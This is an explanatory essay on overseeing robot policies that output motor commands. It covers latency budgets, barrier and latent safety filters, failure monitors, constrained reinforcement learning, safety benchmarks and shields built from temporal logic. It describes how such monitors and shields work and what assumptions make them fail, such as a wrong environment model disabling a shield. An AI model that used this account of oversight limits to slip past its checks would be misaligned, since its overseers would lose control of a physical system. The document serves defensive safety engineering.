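# Overseeing AI agents that output low-level actions instead of language

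## What the policy outputs and why people cannot read it

A robot policy is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. On a traditional assembly line, engineers write those commands in advance for one repeated job, such as spray-painting a car, so everyone knows where the arm will go. A general-purpose policy is instead a neural network that learns from recorded demonstrations. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "place the dishes in the sink", and outputs the motion. Roboticists call this kind of network a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Because nobody has specified the motion in advance, a person or another system has to check it while the robot runs and step in before it does harm.

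Overseers check AI agents that work in text mostly by reading. A person or a second model can read an email before it is sent or a line of code before it runs, and often the reasoning behind it as well. A VLA outputs a stream of numbers, and an overseer can learn almost nothing by reading them.

### A quarter of a second of output

Researchers test many VLAs on a simulated robot arm in LIBERO, a benchmark of household-style tasks. Each command to the arm is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one to open or close the gripper. The arm takes about 20 commands a second. Each call to the model produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands. The five commands below are an invented example in this format, where 1 is the largest change the controller accepts in one step.

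| Time (s) | x | y | z | Roll | Pitch | Yaw | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.62 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.10 | −0.58 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 |

Someone who knows the convention can tell from these 35 numbers that the gripper is closed and moving down, slowing as it goes and drifting slightly to one side. They can't tell what it is holding or what is underneath. The same motion could set a phone on a charging mat, as intended, or ruin it by lowering it into a sink full of water. A danger that depends on what the objects are, and not only on where they are, is called a semantic hazard.

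Real output is no easier to read. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, gives the sample "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217" from RT-2, the 2023 Google model that started the VLA line. Lee explains the numbers as target coordinates, target angles and a gripper opening, but Google's own paper on RT-2 defines the six middle values as displacements from the current pose, with 128 meaning roughly "no change on this axis". Either convention is reasonable, and a reader cannot tell from the string which one applies.

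### How a VLA turns images into motion

Google's PaLM-E, announced in March 2023, output English commands such as "move the blue block to the left", which a smaller model on the robot translated into motion. According to Lee, the plan for RT-2 was to delete the smaller model and train the big one to control the robot directly, using more than 130,000 demonstrations that human operators had recorded over 17 months. This worked very well. RT-2 could, for example, move a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift, although no robot data had ever included her. But the change also removed the only point where an overseer could have read an English command before the arm moved.

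Current VLAs follow the same basic design but have a better way of producing numbers. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, takes camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the written task as inputs. At run time, the model first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates an action chunk to carry it out (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0.5*, 2025).

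A model can generate that chunk as tokens, one after another, the way a language model writes words. RT-2 did this. It makes training efficient but is slow at run time, so π0.5 learns from tokens first and then switches to a method called flow matching. In training, the method takes a real chunk *A* from a demonstration, mixes it with random noise *ε* of the same shape, and gives the network the mixture

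*A*<sup>τ</sup> = τ*A* + (1 − τ)*ε*, with τ between 0 and 1.

The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real chunk, *A* − *ε* (some papers write it with the opposite sign). At run time there is no real chunk to aim at, so the process starts from pure noise and takes *K* small steps in whatever direction the network *V* predicts:

*A*<sup>τ+1/K</sup> = *A*<sup>τ</sup> + (1/*K*) *V*(*A*<sup>τ</sup>, images, instruction, joint positions).

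π0.5 takes 10 steps to turn the noise into a chunk of commands. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 works on the same principle, according to *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Each step is another pass through the action network and adds delay, so *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the commands the robot has just executed instead of from noise. The intermediate stages are only partly denoised commands, so an overseer has no draft of the motion in words to read at any point.

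π0.5 outputs at least 900 numbers every second. It controls two arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a torso lift with 18 or 19 numbers per command, at 50 commands a second. Its successor, π0.7, generates a chunk of 50 commands per call, but the robot executes only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new chunk (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). At 50 commands a second, the robot switches every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The heavier UR5e arms run at 20 commands a second, so they switch every 0.75 or 1.25 seconds. Figure's Helix, a policy for humanoids, runs at 200 commands a second.

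Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids, including a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, but *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) gives no control rate. Parada announced the newest version on November 10 in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

An overseer may not have direct access to the model. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a cloud service that offers the company's latest models to other firms. A customer's robot sends its observations to the service and gets commands back. Checks that need the network's internal values work only if the provider exposes them. Physical Intelligence also plans to keep updating the models, so a monitor tuned on one version may soon be applied to another.

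### Why text oversight does not carry over

Much of the problem is that a command's meaning depends on the scene, as in the phone example. It also depends on the robot's configuration. Black and colleagues rescale every action dimension to run from −1 to 1, using the range in each training dataset, so a raw 0.4 from the model is a different distance on different machines. In π0.7, a word in the prompt switches the same model between joint commands and gripper commands.

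Text agents have some of this trouble too, since a command to delete a folder can be harmless or ruinous depending on the folder. But a reviewer can take as long as needed to look up the folder, and even a crude keyword filter will catch some bad text without any context. Robot commands have no keywords to filter, and apart from limits on speed and reach, no value between −1 and 1 is bad in itself.

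Commands also come too fast for a person to approve each one. At 50 commands a second, the person would have 20 milliseconds for each. Approving whole chunks would still leave little time, because π0.7 moves on to the next chunk within half a second and a person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a light coming on. Pausing the robot until someone approves might be tolerable for an arm stacking boxes, but a humanoid in mid-stride or an arm halfway through pouring a kettle cannot safely wait.

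A robot's mistakes are also harder to undo than a coding agent's. A coding agent can work in a sandbox, on a copy, with backups, but no backup can restore a broken cup or an injured hand. By default, there may also be very little to check the network's output before it reaches the motors. On the π0.5 robots, simple controllers move each joint towards the position the model outputs, "without any additional trajectory planning or collision detection", so the arm attempts any movement the model specifies.

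A policy that performs well on average can still make dangerous mistakes. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time. It makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. This calculation treats each movement separately, but mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists such compounding errors among the main things that undermine learned policies. For example, a slightly bad grasp leaves the robot in a position that the demonstrations never covered, which makes the next command worse.

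Finally, a reviewer has no single correct action to compare the output against. If a vase stands between the gripper and a cup, the gripper can go round it on the left or the right, but the average of those two paths goes straight through the vase. Ai and colleagues ran into this problem in training. A model that learns naively from demonstrations with different strategies averages them and performs worse, so they label each demonstration with details of how the robot did the task. Flow matching also helps, since each random starting point can lead to one complete motion instead of a blend. But two calls on the same scene can then return quite different commands, both of them good. An overseer therefore can't flag a chunk merely because it differs from the demonstrations, and a chunk that lies between two good ones may be the most dangerous of all.

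Some VLAs do write text alongside the motion. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a system in which an orchestrator, a language-capable model, plans the task and calls the VLA for each step. The VLA can then write out its next move before making it, in phrases like "left arm moves forward". The team argues that people can use these traces to predict what the robot will do next. That seems right, but the traces leave out most of what decides whether a motion is safe. Ai and colleagues make the same point about subtasks, noting that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. The text and the commands are also separate outputs, so someone has to test whether they agree.

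Robots with arms are the clearest case, but the problem extends to other agents. Rachman and colleagues count self-driving taxis among today's robots, and a person can't interpret a steering angle of four degrees without seeing the road. Raw mouse and key events from a software agent operating a computer are also hard to interpret on their own. A click at a given pixel could close a window or send a payment, depending on what is on the screen. Unlike a car on a motorway, such an agent can at least stop between clicks.

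### Describing safety without words

If people can't judge the commands by reading them, they can instead judge where the commands take the robot. Control engineers have terms for describing this.

The state, *x*, is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as joint angles, speeds, and the positions of objects and people. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the command, *x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *f*(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>). The safe set is the collection of states the system must never leave. For a care robot, it might be all states in which the arm is at least 10 centimetres from anyone's face.

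A useful safety check has to predict where the arm will go, which requires knowing its dynamics, as well as check that it is inside the safe set now. Suppose the safe set ends 10 centimetres from a person's face. An arm that is 12 centimetres away and moving towards the face at one metre per second is still inside, but it will cross the edge in 20 milliseconds, which is the length of a single command at π0.5's rate. No motor can stop a heavy arm that fast.

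It also needs the state, and a robot never has all of it. A VLA gets images and joint readings but no direct measurement of the cup's weight or the coffee's temperature, and the part of π0.5 that generates motion doesn't use the rear camera.

Both the policy and its checks become less trustworthy when a scene is out of distribution, meaning unlike the data a model was trained on. Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on data from 3 to 104 locations, then had the robot pick up items from familiar and unfamiliar categories in new kitchens. Training on more locations improved performance on both, but performance on the familiar categories improved faster. So an overseer should expect more failures with objects from outside the training data, even when the robot otherwise does well in a kitchen.

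Many of the numbers on VLA safety come from LIBERO, a set of 130 tasks for a simulated arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer. Researchers often add obstacles or hazards to these tasks. Collisions are easy to count because a simulator records the exact position of everything. The Gemini Robotics Team ran over 90% of their evaluation episodes for Gemini Robotics 1.5 in simulation, after finding that models ranked in much the same order there as on real robots. That is good evidence that simulation can show which of two methods is better, but much weaker evidence that a 2% collision rate in simulation will be 2% in someone's kitchen.

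Three measures are very common. The success rate is the share of runs that finish the task. The collision rate is the share of runs with unwanted contact, though papers differ on which contacts count. The safe-success rate is the share of runs that finish the task without causing the harm being measured. It is the most informative of the three, and it can't be calculated from the other two. If 80 of 100 runs succeed and 30 have a collision, the safe-success rate could be anywhere from 50%, if every collision happened in a successful run, to 70%, if as many as possible happened in failed runs. The collision rate is worth little by itself, because a robot that never moves gets a perfect score. The success rate can leave out collisions entirely. In the object test above, a run counted as a success if the item ended up in the right place, whatever the arm bumped into on the way.

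An oversight stack for a VLA combines up to four parts. A safety filter sits between the policy and the robot and changes or blocks unsafe commands. A failure monitor is a learned detector that scores a running episode and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. A fallback is what the robot does, such as stopping or handing control to a person, when the filter finds no safe command or the monitor raises an alarm. In language-level oversight, a model or a person checks the instructions, plans or proposed actions.

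## Deciding which layer handles which hazard

The builder of a robot's oversight first lists the ways the robot could do harm, then assigns each hazard to a layer: safety training for the policy, a safety filter, a failure monitor or a language-level check. Suppose a VLA controls a kitchen robot, and someone asks it to clear the counter. Its arm could hit a glass or spill a bag of flour. It could drop a phone into a sink full of water along with the plates, or stall halfway through the job. It could also obey a harmful request, such as pouring drain cleaner into a juice jug.

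The choice of layer depends mostly on how much warning a hazard gives and what information a check needs. A check may have only a fifth of a second before the glass falls, but it can predict the collision from positions and speeds alone. The phone is safe until the gripper lowers or releases it, but a check has to recognize both the phone and the water.

### What fits into a control step

At LIBERO's rate of 20 commands a second, a check on every command must finish within 50 milliseconds. A barrier program easily meets that limit. It is a small optimisation problem that finds the command closest to the policy's own among those that keep the arm clear of a marked obstacle. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) ran one on a laptop processor, and 99% of its runs took 2.2 ms or less.

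The program needs the obstacle's position, which takes much longer to find. Agarwal and Raghunathan's system does the slow part once, before the arm moves. A vision-language model names the object to protect (1,146 ms), and a detector finds it in the camera images (458 ms). The system then follows the object with optical flow, which tracks how small patches of the image shift between frames. This step runs at every fifth command and takes 3.1 ms.

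The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead locates every object again at each step. It takes 49.3 ms on average: 19.3 ms to outline the objects, 9.1 ms for depth, 9.4 ms to work out which object the robot is reaching for and 11.4 ms for the barrier program. That average is less than a millisecond under the deadline, so some steps presumably run over. The policy ran on a separate GPU. Each policy call took 243 ms, or about 30 ms per command when spread over eight commands, so a single GPU running the policy and the filter in turn would have missed the deadline. On Physical Intelligence's own robots, which take 50 commands a second, the full filter would be far too slow, but the 2.2 ms barrier program would still fit.

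The policy is often the slowest part of the loop. On Agarwal and Raghunathan's laptop, the released version of π0.5 took 343 ms per call. Removing an unused camera input, shortening the space for text and halving the number of denoising steps cut this to 177 ms. Averaged over ten commands, the policy, barrier program and tracking together take only 20.3 ms of each 50 ms step. But the arm must still wait 177 ms for each new chunk of commands unless the next call starts before the current chunk runs out.

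Checks by general-purpose language models take much longer. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds per check and that a task needed ten or more checks, which adds up to over three minutes of waiting per task.

| Computation | Time | When it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier program (Agarwal and Raghunathan) | 2.2 ms | Every command |
| Optical flow (Agarwal and Raghunathan) | 3.1 ms | Every command, though every fifth was enough |
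| Filter with full perception (Park and colleagues) | 49 ms | Every command at 20 a second, just barely |
| π0.5 call | 177–343 ms | Once per chunk |
| Object detector (Agarwal and Raghunathan) | 458 ms | Before the arm moves |
| Naming the hazard (Agarwal and Raghunathan) | 1,146 ms | Before the arm moves |
| Check by a general-purpose model (Zhu and colleagues) | About 20 s | Before the task, or while the robot waits |

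If the gripper is 10 centimetres from the glass and moving at half a metre per second, it will hit the glass in 200 ms. The barrier program can correct four commands in that time, while the object detector would still be running when the glass fell. Slow checks should therefore run at points where the robot can safely stand still. Zhu and colleagues later switched to faster decision models that added under 2% to the total run time, but even these review whole actions rather than individual motor commands.

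### What unfiltered policies get wrong

A policy can complete most of its tasks and still be unsafe. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's simulations, π0.5 without a filter completed 63% of tasks near a hazard that was usually moving, but disturbed the hazard, meaning displaced it by more than a millimetre, in 66% of runs. The rate was still high, at 54%, when counting only runs in which the robot touched the object.

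*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks such failures down by type. Its simulated benchmark has 75 tasks in five suites, each with three levels of difficulty. Four suites test movement: grasping objects by a safe part, interacting with a simulated person, avoiding clutter on a table, and avoiding a hand that is holding something in mid-air. The fifth tests whether a model recognises unsafe instructions.

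The team fine-tuned eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. They kept the hardest level of every suite out of the training data, so that level contains unfamiliar object orientations, reworded instructions, new obstacles and new hand poses. Any safety violation ends a run and counts as a failure, so the success rates include only runs completed without a violation. The table gives each model's average over the three levels.

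| Model | Grasping | Human interaction | Table clutter | Hand in mid-air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 58% | 86% | 59% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 45% | 78% | 52% | 52% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 38% | 73% | 49% | 51% |
| VLA-JEPA | 40% | 75% | 50% | 48% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 44% | 72% | 49% | 52% |
| UniVLA | 23% | 38% | 36% | 22% |
| π0 | 28% | 26% | 4% | 3% |
| OpenVLA | 6% | 9% | 10% | 7% |

Unfamiliar orientations lowered performance the most. π0.5 fell from 79% to 35% between the easiest and hardest grasping levels, and OpenVLA-OFT fell from 50% to 1%. Rewording the instructions barely affected π0.5, which scored 83% on the hardest human-interaction tasks.

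Collisions depended heavily on the training data. Without any fine-tuning, π0.5 collided in 76% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 80%. Fine-tuning on demonstrations without obstacles reduced these rates only to 60% and 64%. After training on the collision-free demonstrations, π0.5 collided in 2.7% of runs on the easiest table-clutter tasks. On the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, it collided in 10.0% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 11.7%. With the obstacles removed from the table, π0.5 went straight to the target, which suggests it had learned more than a set of memorised detours.

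Cui and colleagues describe a "generalization-safety tension" in these results: more varied training data makes the motion safer, but the robot still often fails to do the job. Going from 50 to 500 demonstrations per task cut π0.5's collisions on the hardest hand-avoidance tasks from 12.7% to 10.0%, but raised success only from 48.9% to 51.3%. "Tension" is a slightly odd word for this, since both numbers improved. A collision filter would not help with the other 39% of runs, which neither succeeded nor ended in a collision. In failures of this kind, the arm halted, swung back and forth until time ran out, got stuck in an awkward pose or picked up the wrong bowl.

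A policy can also become more dangerous while its success rate barely changes. When the team rearranged the objects in the easiest table-clutter tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate more than doubled, from 2.7% to 6.3%.

For the fifth suite, Cui and colleagues showed two reasoning models an image and an instruction and asked whether the action was safe. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly harmful instructions, 40% of those with a hidden physical danger and 20% of subtle traps that depended on the scene. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36%. Both are small models that had no training on the benchmark, so larger ones can probably do better. The refusal rate is also a flawed measure, since a model that refuses everything gets 100%.

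### Training safety into the policy

Demonstrations are one way to teach safe behaviour. Another is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises in simulation, earns reward for finishing tasks and has to keep its safety violations under a limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this to VLAs. The training problem is to

maximise *J*<sub>r</sub>(*θ*) subject to *J*<sub>c,i</sub>(*θ*) ≤ *b*<sub>i</sub> for every type of hazard *i*.

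Here *θ* stands for the policy's parameters, *J*<sub>r</sub> is its expected total reward in a run, *J*<sub>c,i</sub> is its expected total cost from hazard *i*, and *b*<sub>i</sub> is the limit. The standard way to solve this is to give each hazard a price *λ*<sub>i</sub> and look for

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>λ≥0</sub> [ −*J*<sub>r</sub>(*θ*) + Σ<sub>i</sub> *λ*<sub>i</sub>(*J*<sub>c,i</sub>(*θ*) − *b*<sub>i</sub>) ].

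The penalty rises while the robot is over the limit and falls while it is under, so nobody has to guess in advance how to weigh broken glasses against finished tasks. In the team's tests, robots trained with fixed penalties succeeded less often at the same limit.

Each unsafe event counts as 1 toward a limit. The team defined five types: getting stuck or colliding in tight corners, hitting objects the robot saw earlier but can no longer see, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects such as a knife on a table edge, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. A mobile robot trained for 15 to 25 million steps, depending on the task, with 150,000 simulated indoor scenes available. The limit was 20% of the level at which FLaRe, a method that trains only for task success, had settled.

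The robot's average cost per run fell from 12.4 to 1.9 for finding an object, from 7.1 to 0.4 for picking one up, and from 43.4 to 8.1 for doing both. This is the 83.58% reduction in the paper's abstract. Mean success rose from 78% to 81%. On impossible tasks, the policy's average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, because it tended to stop moving instead of crashing into things.

This is a large improvement, but a robot that commits eight violations every time it fetches something isn't safe. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) retested SafeVLA and counted a run as successful only if it had no violations. By that standard, SafeVLA succeeded in 59% of navigation runs and 34% of fetching runs.

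One problem is that the constraint applies to the average across runs. With a limit of two violations per run, a robot could have 99 runs without a violation, then one with 200, and still comply. Tayal and Nambi therefore train a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state. If it can, the policy learns only from the task reward. Otherwise, it learns only to get back to safety. Across five simulated environments, this cut safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised violation-free success by 13 percentage points, though safety cost did not reach zero in any of them. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy in a world model, a learned model that predicts what the camera will see after given actions, so the policy can learn from predicted collisions.

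### Training compared with runtime filtering

Safety training uses none of the 50 ms budget, because the trained robot runs the same kind of network as before. Training can also cover hazards that are hard to express as distances, provided the simulator can detect them.

However, nothing in the trained network enforces a limit at run time, as *VLSA* (2025) points out, so its safety depends on how closely the real scene resembles the training data. SafeVLA's cost on the pick-up task rose from 0.37 to 1.82 when Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in the scene. In one of Tayal and Nambi's navigation tests, it rose from 14.6 to 22.7 under new colours and lighting. ShieldVLA held up better, and in one environment its cost fell. When Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA in simple one-room scenes without the five types of hazard, its cost on the object-finding task was nearly three times as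 high. They tested only one pick-up task on real hardware and reported no failure rates.

A runtime filter can protect a newly identified object without retraining the policy. It also keeps working when a provider updates the model behind a cloud service, whereas safety training would need to be repeated or at least retested. But a filter's hard limit is only as reliable as its information about the scene. With a filter running, Agarwal and Raghunathan's robot still disturbed the hazard in 27% of runs.

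I'd be wary of any design that relies on safety training alone or a filter alone. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) treats them as complementary and argues that training alone doesn't make current VLAs consistently reliable. Cui and colleagues, whose benchmark is built around safe training data, also added a barrier filter when they moved to a real robot arm.

### Assigning the kitchen hazards

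The glass is the easiest case, because a barrier program can check distances at every command. The flour is harder, because whether a bag spills depends on how it sags and shifts in the grip, which no simple distance captures. Preventing a spill calls for a latent safety filter, which uses a learned internal representation of the scene instead of measured geometry.

Neither kind of filter is well suited to stopping a robot arm from putting a phone in water. Zhu and colleagues note that a collision-free path can still end with an electronic device in water. In their tests, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water while controlling an arm. The benchmark instruction, "Put the item on the left into the water on the right", doesn't mention a phone, so a language-level check also needs the camera image.

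Stalling needs its own layer partly because filters make it more common. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary hazards, runs that avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when a filter protected the gripper, wrist and forearm. A monitor can be fast enough to check for stalling continuously. Park and colleagues needed only 0.8 ms to measure where π0.5 was directing its attention, and early in a run this signal ranked a successful run above a failed one 89% of the time.

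| Hazard | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arm hits a glass | Barrier filter, on top of safety training | Contact may be only a few commands away, and distance is enough to predict it. Training alone leaves some collisions. |
| Bag spills | Latent safety filter, on top of safety training | The danger develops quickly and has no simple geometry. |
| Phone goes into water | Language-level check before each step | The check must identify the objects, and the robot can safely hold the phone while it waits. |
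| Robot stalls | Failure monitor | Each command may look fine, and the problem only shows over many of them. |
| Robot obeys a harmful request | Language-level check before the task | The arm is not moving yet, so there is time for a slow check of the instruction and the scene. |

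## Blocking actions with shields computed from formal rules

A shield is a safety filter with a proof that the robot will never break a given rule, whatever the policy outputs, as long as the shield's model of the environment is right. To build one, an engineer writes the rule in formal logic, and a program computes in advance which actions could lead to a violation. Shields work well for an agent that chooses between a few named actions, but badly for one that outputs seven continuous numbers 20 times a second.

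### From a written rule to a list of blocked actions

Engineers usually write the rule in linear temporal logic. It starts from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "The robot is in the lab", an example from *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). To the usual "and", "or" and "not" it adds operators for time: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". For a robot in a corridor that ends in a flight of stairs, the rule could be

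G ¬stairs,

which means that the robot is never on the stairs. Logicians call this a safety rule, because any violation happens at a definite step and nothing later can undo it. "F charged", meaning that the robot eventually charges its battery, is not a safety rule. However long the robot has put it off, it might still do it.

A program then translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states depending on what is true at each step. One of these states means "violated". The stairs rule needs only two states, but rules about sequences need more because the automaton has to keep count. For example, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) used the rule that a robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

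The automaton only detects violations. To prevent them, the program also needs a model of the environment that lists every state that might follow each state and action. Researchers call this model an abstraction because it omits details irrelevant to the rule. Suppose the corridor has cells 0 to 5, with the stairs at 5, and the robot can go forward, stay or go back. "Forward" moves it one or two cells because its wheels are imprecise. Cell 4 is so slippery that any action there may end in a slide to 5.

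The program combines the automaton and the model into a game. The robot picks an action, and an imaginary opponent picks the worst outcome that the model allows. The losing set contains every state from which the opponent can force a violation. It starts as *L*<sub>0</sub> = {5} and grows by the rule

*L*<sub>k+1</sub> = *L*<sub>k</sub> ∪ {*s* : every action in *s* has a possible next state in *L*<sub>k</sub>}.

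The first round adds cell 4 to the losing set, because every action there may lead to cell 5. Cell 3 isn't added, because the robot can stay there. Later rounds add no other cells, so the losing set is {4, 5}, and the shield blocks every action that might lead into it.

| Cell | "Forward" may lead to | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or 2 | Forward, stay, back |
| 1 | 2 or 3 | Forward, stay, back |
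| 2 | 3 or 4 | Stay, back |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | Stay, back |
| 4 | 5 | None is safe |

A check of only the next step would block "forward" in cell 3 but allow it in cell 2, because moving two cells from there still leaves the robot short of the stairs. The robot could then reach cell 4, where it is too late for any filter to help.

Alshiekh and colleagues worked through a larger example, a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Once the inflow valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres flow in per second. The combined game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit follows from the rules without being written into them, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

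### Offering safe actions or correcting the chosen one

A pre-shield sits before the policy and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. In cell 2, the list would be "stay" and "back". A post-shield sits after the policy and changes its choice only if that choice is unsafe. (Some papers use the same two terms for shielding during training and shielding afterwards, which is confusing.)

A post-shield needs only the policy's output, so it can work with a closed model behind a cloud service. But when it blocks an action, it has to pick a replacement. In cell 2, "stay" and "back" are equally safe, but perhaps only one of them helps with the task. Alshiekh and colleagues let the policy output a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) take the safe action closest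 to the policy's own, and describe choosing the best replacement as an open problem.

A post-shield that takes over may also need to give control back. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) builds shields for rules with real-time deadlines and tests them on a simulated platoon of cars. One version guarantees that the original controller regains full control within a fixed time.

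### What the proof assumes

In any state outside the losing set, at least one action is sure to keep the robot outside it, because otherwise the program would have added that state to the set. The shield allows only such actions, so a robot that starts outside the losing set never enters it and never runs out of allowed actions.

This holds for any policy, however badly trained, as long as the model includes every outcome that can happen, the shield reads the current state correctly, and every action passes through the shield. If "forward" occasionally moved the robot three cells and the model omitted that outcome, the shield would let the robot go from cell 1 straight to cell 4.

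In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, a wrong model can also disable the shield. The shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so if the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won and the shield allows every action from then on. The builder should therefore treat such a mismatch as an alarm and stop the robot. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes detecting the broken assumption at run time, repairing it and computing a new shield.

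Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, given the model. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice is sure to prevent. If someone has dried the floor in cell 4 but the model still lists it as slippery, the shield keeps blocking "forward" in cell 2 unnecessarily. An engineer who is unsure about the environment can make the shield safer by adding more possible outcomes to the model, but each one may leave the robot less freedom to do its job.

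### From the first experiments to changing environments

The idea of attaching a shield to a control system dates from 2015. Alshiekh and colleagues applied it to agents that learn by trial and error. They computed shields for two grid worlds, a simulated car and the water tank, each in two seconds or less. The car moved 3 pixels per step, and its shield used only information about which walls were within 60 pixels. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's performance.

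The conditions in these tests were fairly favorable to the method. The models of the grid worlds were exact, and the *Seaquest* shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the emulator. The tests show that the construction works when its assumptions hold, which already followed from the proof.

Often no action is completely safe. Other people move unpredictably, and a strict shield might then block everything. A probabilistic shield instead computes the chance that each action leads to a violation and blocks those above a threshold. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, set the threshold relative to the safest option. They allow an action if

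*δ* × (its risk) ≤ (the lowest risk available), with *δ* between 0 and 1.

If the safest action has a 2% risk and *δ* is 0.5, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 4%. The safest action always passes, so the agent has at least one move available. A fixed limit of 1% would block every action in this example.

Their shield also runs online, meaning it computes risks during operation and only for situations that may come up soon. They tested it on a two-player version of the game *Snake*. While the snake travels down a corridor, the shield computes the risk of each turn at the next crossing. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the worst case, but the time grew exponentially, and looking nearly 30 steps ahead could take minutes. Computing a full shield in advance for a comparable game had taken about six hours. The agent trained with the shield won about 96%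 of its games, against 54% for the agent trained without it.

Online shields guarantee less, however. They calculate risk over only the next few steps, because over an unlimited time the chance of at least one violation is often 100%. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, a survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), adds that the computing time has no upper bound, so the method suits agents that can safely pause. Even a one-second pause would span 20 commands for a LIBERO arm.

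A robot may also discover new obstacles as it goes. Corsi and colleagues divided the area around a mobile robot into 400 cells, any of which might contain an obstacle. Computing a shield for every combination in advance would take 2<sup>400</sup> computations, so they computed one shield per cell and combined the relevant ones at run time. Keeping only the actions that every shield allows may leave the robot with none, for example if one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The program therefore removes states with no allowed action, then any states that can no longer avoid them, and so on.

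The offline computation took 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Each update at run time took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, up to five times faster than recomputing the shield from scratch. To keep the robot safe around obstacles it hasn't detected yet, the shield treats everything beyond sensor range as forbidden, and the robot keeps using the previous shield until a new one covers its position. The proof holds only if obstacles stand still. In the simulations, the robot sometimes got stuck.

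A robot can obey every safety rule by never moving, so some researchers also enforce progress. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a post-shield that handles "eventually" rules, which require something to happen at some point. Each time the policy does not take an action that would make the required progress, the shield raises that action's probability. An operator can change how strongly the shield does this while the robot runs, for example when its battery is low. The method requires knowing which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is. The team tested it on a robot in a grid world.

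### Training with the shield on

If the shield is on during trial-and-error training, the agent can learn without breaking things. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely slipped into lava. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

The drawback is that the policy may come to depend on the shield. If the robot chooses "forward" in cell 2, the post-shield changes this to "stay", and the robot gets the normal reward, then it has no reason to stop choosing "forward". Alshiekh and colleagues also considered punishing the agent for each corrected choice, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions. They conclude that, with either method, the shield has to stay on after training.

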